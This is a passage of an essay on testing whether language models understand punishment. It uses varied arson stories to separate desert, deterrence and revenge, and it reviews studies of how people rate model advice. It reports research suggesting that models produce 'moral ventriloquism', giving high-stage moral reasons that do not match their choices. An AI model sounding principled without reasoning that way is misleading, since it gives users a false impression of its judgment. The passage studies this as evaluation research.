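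Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested whether models' decisions follow from their reasons. They sorted more than 600 answers from 13 models into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. Kasat and colleagues suspect that models have learned to sound morally mature, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

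The percentages alone don't show that, because someone who had thought hard about all the dilemmas might appeal to principles every time. Kasat and colleagues also found that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to fit a lower stage. This mismatch would count more against understanding, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and he thought that people at the same stage could choose differently. Removing a model's stated reason from the story and checking whether its choice changes would be more informative.

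### When people prefer the model's advice

Some of the best-known evidence for moral competence in models comes from people's ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 Americans rated ten pairs of short passages explaining why acts such as arson, robbery and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral were or weren't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and an undergraduate wrote the other. The researchers chose the best of the students' answers and didn't tell participants that a computer had written any of the passages.

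People rated GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than the student's. On average, they agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. Once they knew a computer had written half of the passages, 80% of them picked out its passages more than half the time, perhaps partly because they seemed better.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a tougher standard, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times's Ethicist column. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

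These ratings show that people like the advice, but they may like it for reasons unrelated to its quality. GPT-4's passages were somewhat longer than the students'. A 2025 reply to Aharoni and colleagues is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Beliefs about the author also matter. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with justifications they thought a human had written, regardless of who wrote them.

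Even perfect raters would see only one answer to each question, so a model that had memorised one of Appiah's columns would deserve the same rating as Appiah. The difference between them would appear only when someone changed the facts. Maximilian Maier and colleagues changed the wording instead, and found what PsyPost describes as a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" that people don't share. A model with this bias might approve of an act or condemn it depending on whether "yes" or "no" meant approval.

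### A test that separates the three concepts

One can build a test for revenge, retribution and deterrence by changing the facts of a single crime. Suppose a man burns down a neighbour's barn to raise the price of hay, and makes £3,000. A farmhand was asleep in the loft. The police catch the man, and a court sentences him. Four details vary:

- **Harm.** The farmhand escapes unhurt, or he loses a hand.
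- **Intent.** The arsonist had good reason to think the barn was empty, or he knew the farmhand was inside.
- **Detection.** The police catch half of all barn-burners, or one in ten.
- **Publicity.** The newspapers report the sentence, or only the arsonist and the court ever know of it.

Harm and intent affect what punishment a person deserves, while detection and publicity affect what punishment is needed to deter others. Carlsmith and colleagues varied similar details when they tested students. Two versions of each of the four details make 16 stories, and the tester asks the model three questions about each story, in separate conversations. What punishment does the man deserve? What is the smallest fine that would stop other people from burning a barn for the same gain? What would the farmhand, who wants revenge, like to happen to the man?

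For the question about deterrence, the story adds that would-be arsonists weigh gains and losses in money, know what share of barn-burners the police catch, and learn about fines only from the newspapers. By Bentham's condition, the fine has to exceed £3,000 divided by the chance of getting caught, which is £6,000 if the police catch half of offenders and £30,000 if they catch one in ten.

| Change to the story | What he deserves | What would deter others | What the farmhand wants |
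|---|---|---|---|
| The farmhand loses a hand | More, on most views | No change | More |
| The arsonist knew he was inside | More | No change | More |
| The police catch one in ten, not half | No change | £30,000 instead of £6,000 | No change |
| Nobody else hears of the sentence | No change | No fine works | Little change |

The farmhand's injury doesn't affect the second question because the arsonist gains £3,000 either way. A government might try harder to prevent fires that maim people, so the question is about the smallest fine that would deter the arsonist, not how much effort prevention deserves.

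Some philosophers think that luck can't affect what a person deserves. If the arsonist did the same thing in both stories, they would say he deserves the same punishment whether or not the farmhand loses a hand. This is a reasonable view, so the test should accept that answer, but only if the model gives this reason and applies it consistently in other cases.

Harm and intent affect desert and revenge in much the same way, so the tester has to change something else to tell the two apart. Two of Nozick's contrasts suggest what to change. If the tester asks about a stranger instead of the farmhand, the answer about revenge should change, but the answer about desert should not. If the tester makes the fire a blameless accident, the man deserves no punishment, though the farmhand might still want to hurt him.

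To score the test, the tester compares the average answer across the eight stories that contain a detail with the average across the eight that don't. Suppose that, when asked what the arsonist deserves, a model gives an average of six years if he knew about the farmhand and four if he didn't. That difference is appropriate, but if the model also gives six years when the police catch one in ten and four when they catch half, it has confused desert with deterrence. A model might also take "deter" to mean "be harsh", as the Princeton students seem to have done. Its fines would then be large but the same at both rates of detection.

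Irrelevant details should vary too, such as the day of the fire and the user's mood. Tak and colleagues found that steering models towards anger tended to make them assign more blame and recommend harsher punishments in legal cases when they reasoned before answering. Without that reasoning, the effect sometimes disappeared or reversed. A user's anger doesn't make an arsonist deserve more punishment, so it shouldn't change the answer to the first question. All the details should be scattered through a long, dull account of the night, because Kilov and colleagues found that models did worse when nobody had highlighted the relevant ones.

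### A secret fine and an unfamiliar crime

In a version with hidden punishment, the tax office adds the fine to the arsonist's bill, and neither he nor anyone else notices. However large the fine is, it deters nobody. He deserves to lose as much as before, though a good answer might mention the dispute over whether retribution has to send a message. The farmhand would probably be dissatisfied that the arsonist never knew.

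A model's training data could include all this, so the tester should change the story again. If the tax office tells only the arsonist about the fine, the fine may discourage him from burning another barn, but it can't deter other people. A model that had only learned to connect "secret" with "no deterrence" would probably fail to distinguish these two effects.

The last version uses a setting that nobody has written about, a planet where the sun never sets and a colony's families measure their wealth in hours of shade. Ilse turns her neighbour's awning towards her mushrooms and gains six hours of shade, and his seedlings burn. The wardens notice one in three such acts. The model has to work out that a penalty in shade deters only if it exceeds 18 hours. If the wardens start noticing two in three, the threshold falls to 9 hours.

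Then the wardens sentence Ilse to a month in an unshaded hut, which most colonists dread. But she has a skin disease that sunlight relieves, and she is delighted. A model that understands punishment should recognize that she hasn't really been punished, that her neighbour hasn't got his revenge, and that the sentence may still deter colonists who don't know about her disease. The story has the same structure as the one about the indebted man who is glad to lose his insured barn, but shares hardly any words with it. A tester would need to invent a new setting each time, because later models may be trained on any published story.

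### What passing would show

A model that passed every version would have the three concepts. It would also be using them, since its answers would depend on the facts each concept makes relevant. This would cover much of what Hills means by moral understanding.

Passing would be weaker evidence that the model's verdicts are justified. A model can consistently add two years to the sentence when the arsonist knew about the farmhand even if, as Caruso thinks, nobody deserves to suffer. To evaluate punishment well, it would also have to defend the assumption that people deserve anything and respond sensibly to objections.

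The test can't show that the model cares, because a judge who didn't care could also say correctly what the arsonist deserves. One could instead give a model control of the tax office's computer and see whether it secretly fines an innocent man when a user asks it to. A refusal would be evidence that his innocence influences what the model does, but the model might also refuse because its training discouraged tampering with tax records. More versions of the test could rule out that explanation. Véliz would still object that the model feels nothing for the man, and no pattern of refusals could prove her wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes a stronger sense of moral competence, which requires motivation and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it.

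The test can't show experience either. By the ordinary rules of probability,

odds of experience after passing = odds before × P(pass if it has experience) / P(pass if it has none).

Passing the test is evidence of experience only if a system with experience is more likely to pass than one without it. But a system can work out the right answers from the facts in the story and what people have written about punishment, whether or not it feels anything. If that makes both kinds of system about equally likely to pass, passing barely changes the odds that a system has experience. Failing wouldn't show a lack of experience either, since the Princeton students had feelings and most of them ignored the rate of detection.

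### Whether correct answers are ever enough

A sceptic can reply that no number of correct answers proves understanding. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. It would pass any test of that length, including this one, but hardly anyone would say it understood what it was talking about.

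Block's machine shows that correct answers don't guarantee understanding, not that they are poor evidence of it. Twenty details with two versions each make more than a million stories, and each further detail doubles the number, so no real system could store replies to all the possible stories. A model that gets a large random sample right must be working the answers out somehow, and the sceptic has to say what its method lacks.

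If correct answers were never good enough evidence, we couldn't know that other people understand anything. A teacher decides whether a girl understands long division by giving her new sums and asking her to explain her working. The teacher has never observed the girl's understanding directly and can't rule out that she is like Block's machine, but we still think teachers have some idea of what their pupils understand.

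The sceptic can answer that the teacher already knows the girl has a human brain, learned arithmetic much as the teacher did, and can't have memorised a million sums. A language model has a very different structure and has read more than any person could. These differences are a good reason to test models harder than children, with unfamiliar settings and irrelevant details, but they make understanding a matter of evidence again, so the sceptic has to say which results would change his mind.

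The reply is much stronger for experience than for understanding. People believe that others feel pain partly because others resemble them and behave as they do when in pain. A model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people in pain, so it would talk like them whether or not it felt anything. Talk about pain is supposed to be a sign of a separate feeling, whereas drawing the right inferences about deterrence is part of having the concept.

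Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model, which a teacher can't do with a student. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally", to locate the parts of a model that affect its moral answers. Control sentences on subjects such as the weather in Paris help to separate a response to moral content from a response to wording. A similar search might find where a model represents the arsonist's chance of getting caught. If suppressing that representation disrupted the model's answers about deterrence but not those about desert, it would be hard to argue that the model had merely memorised its answers.
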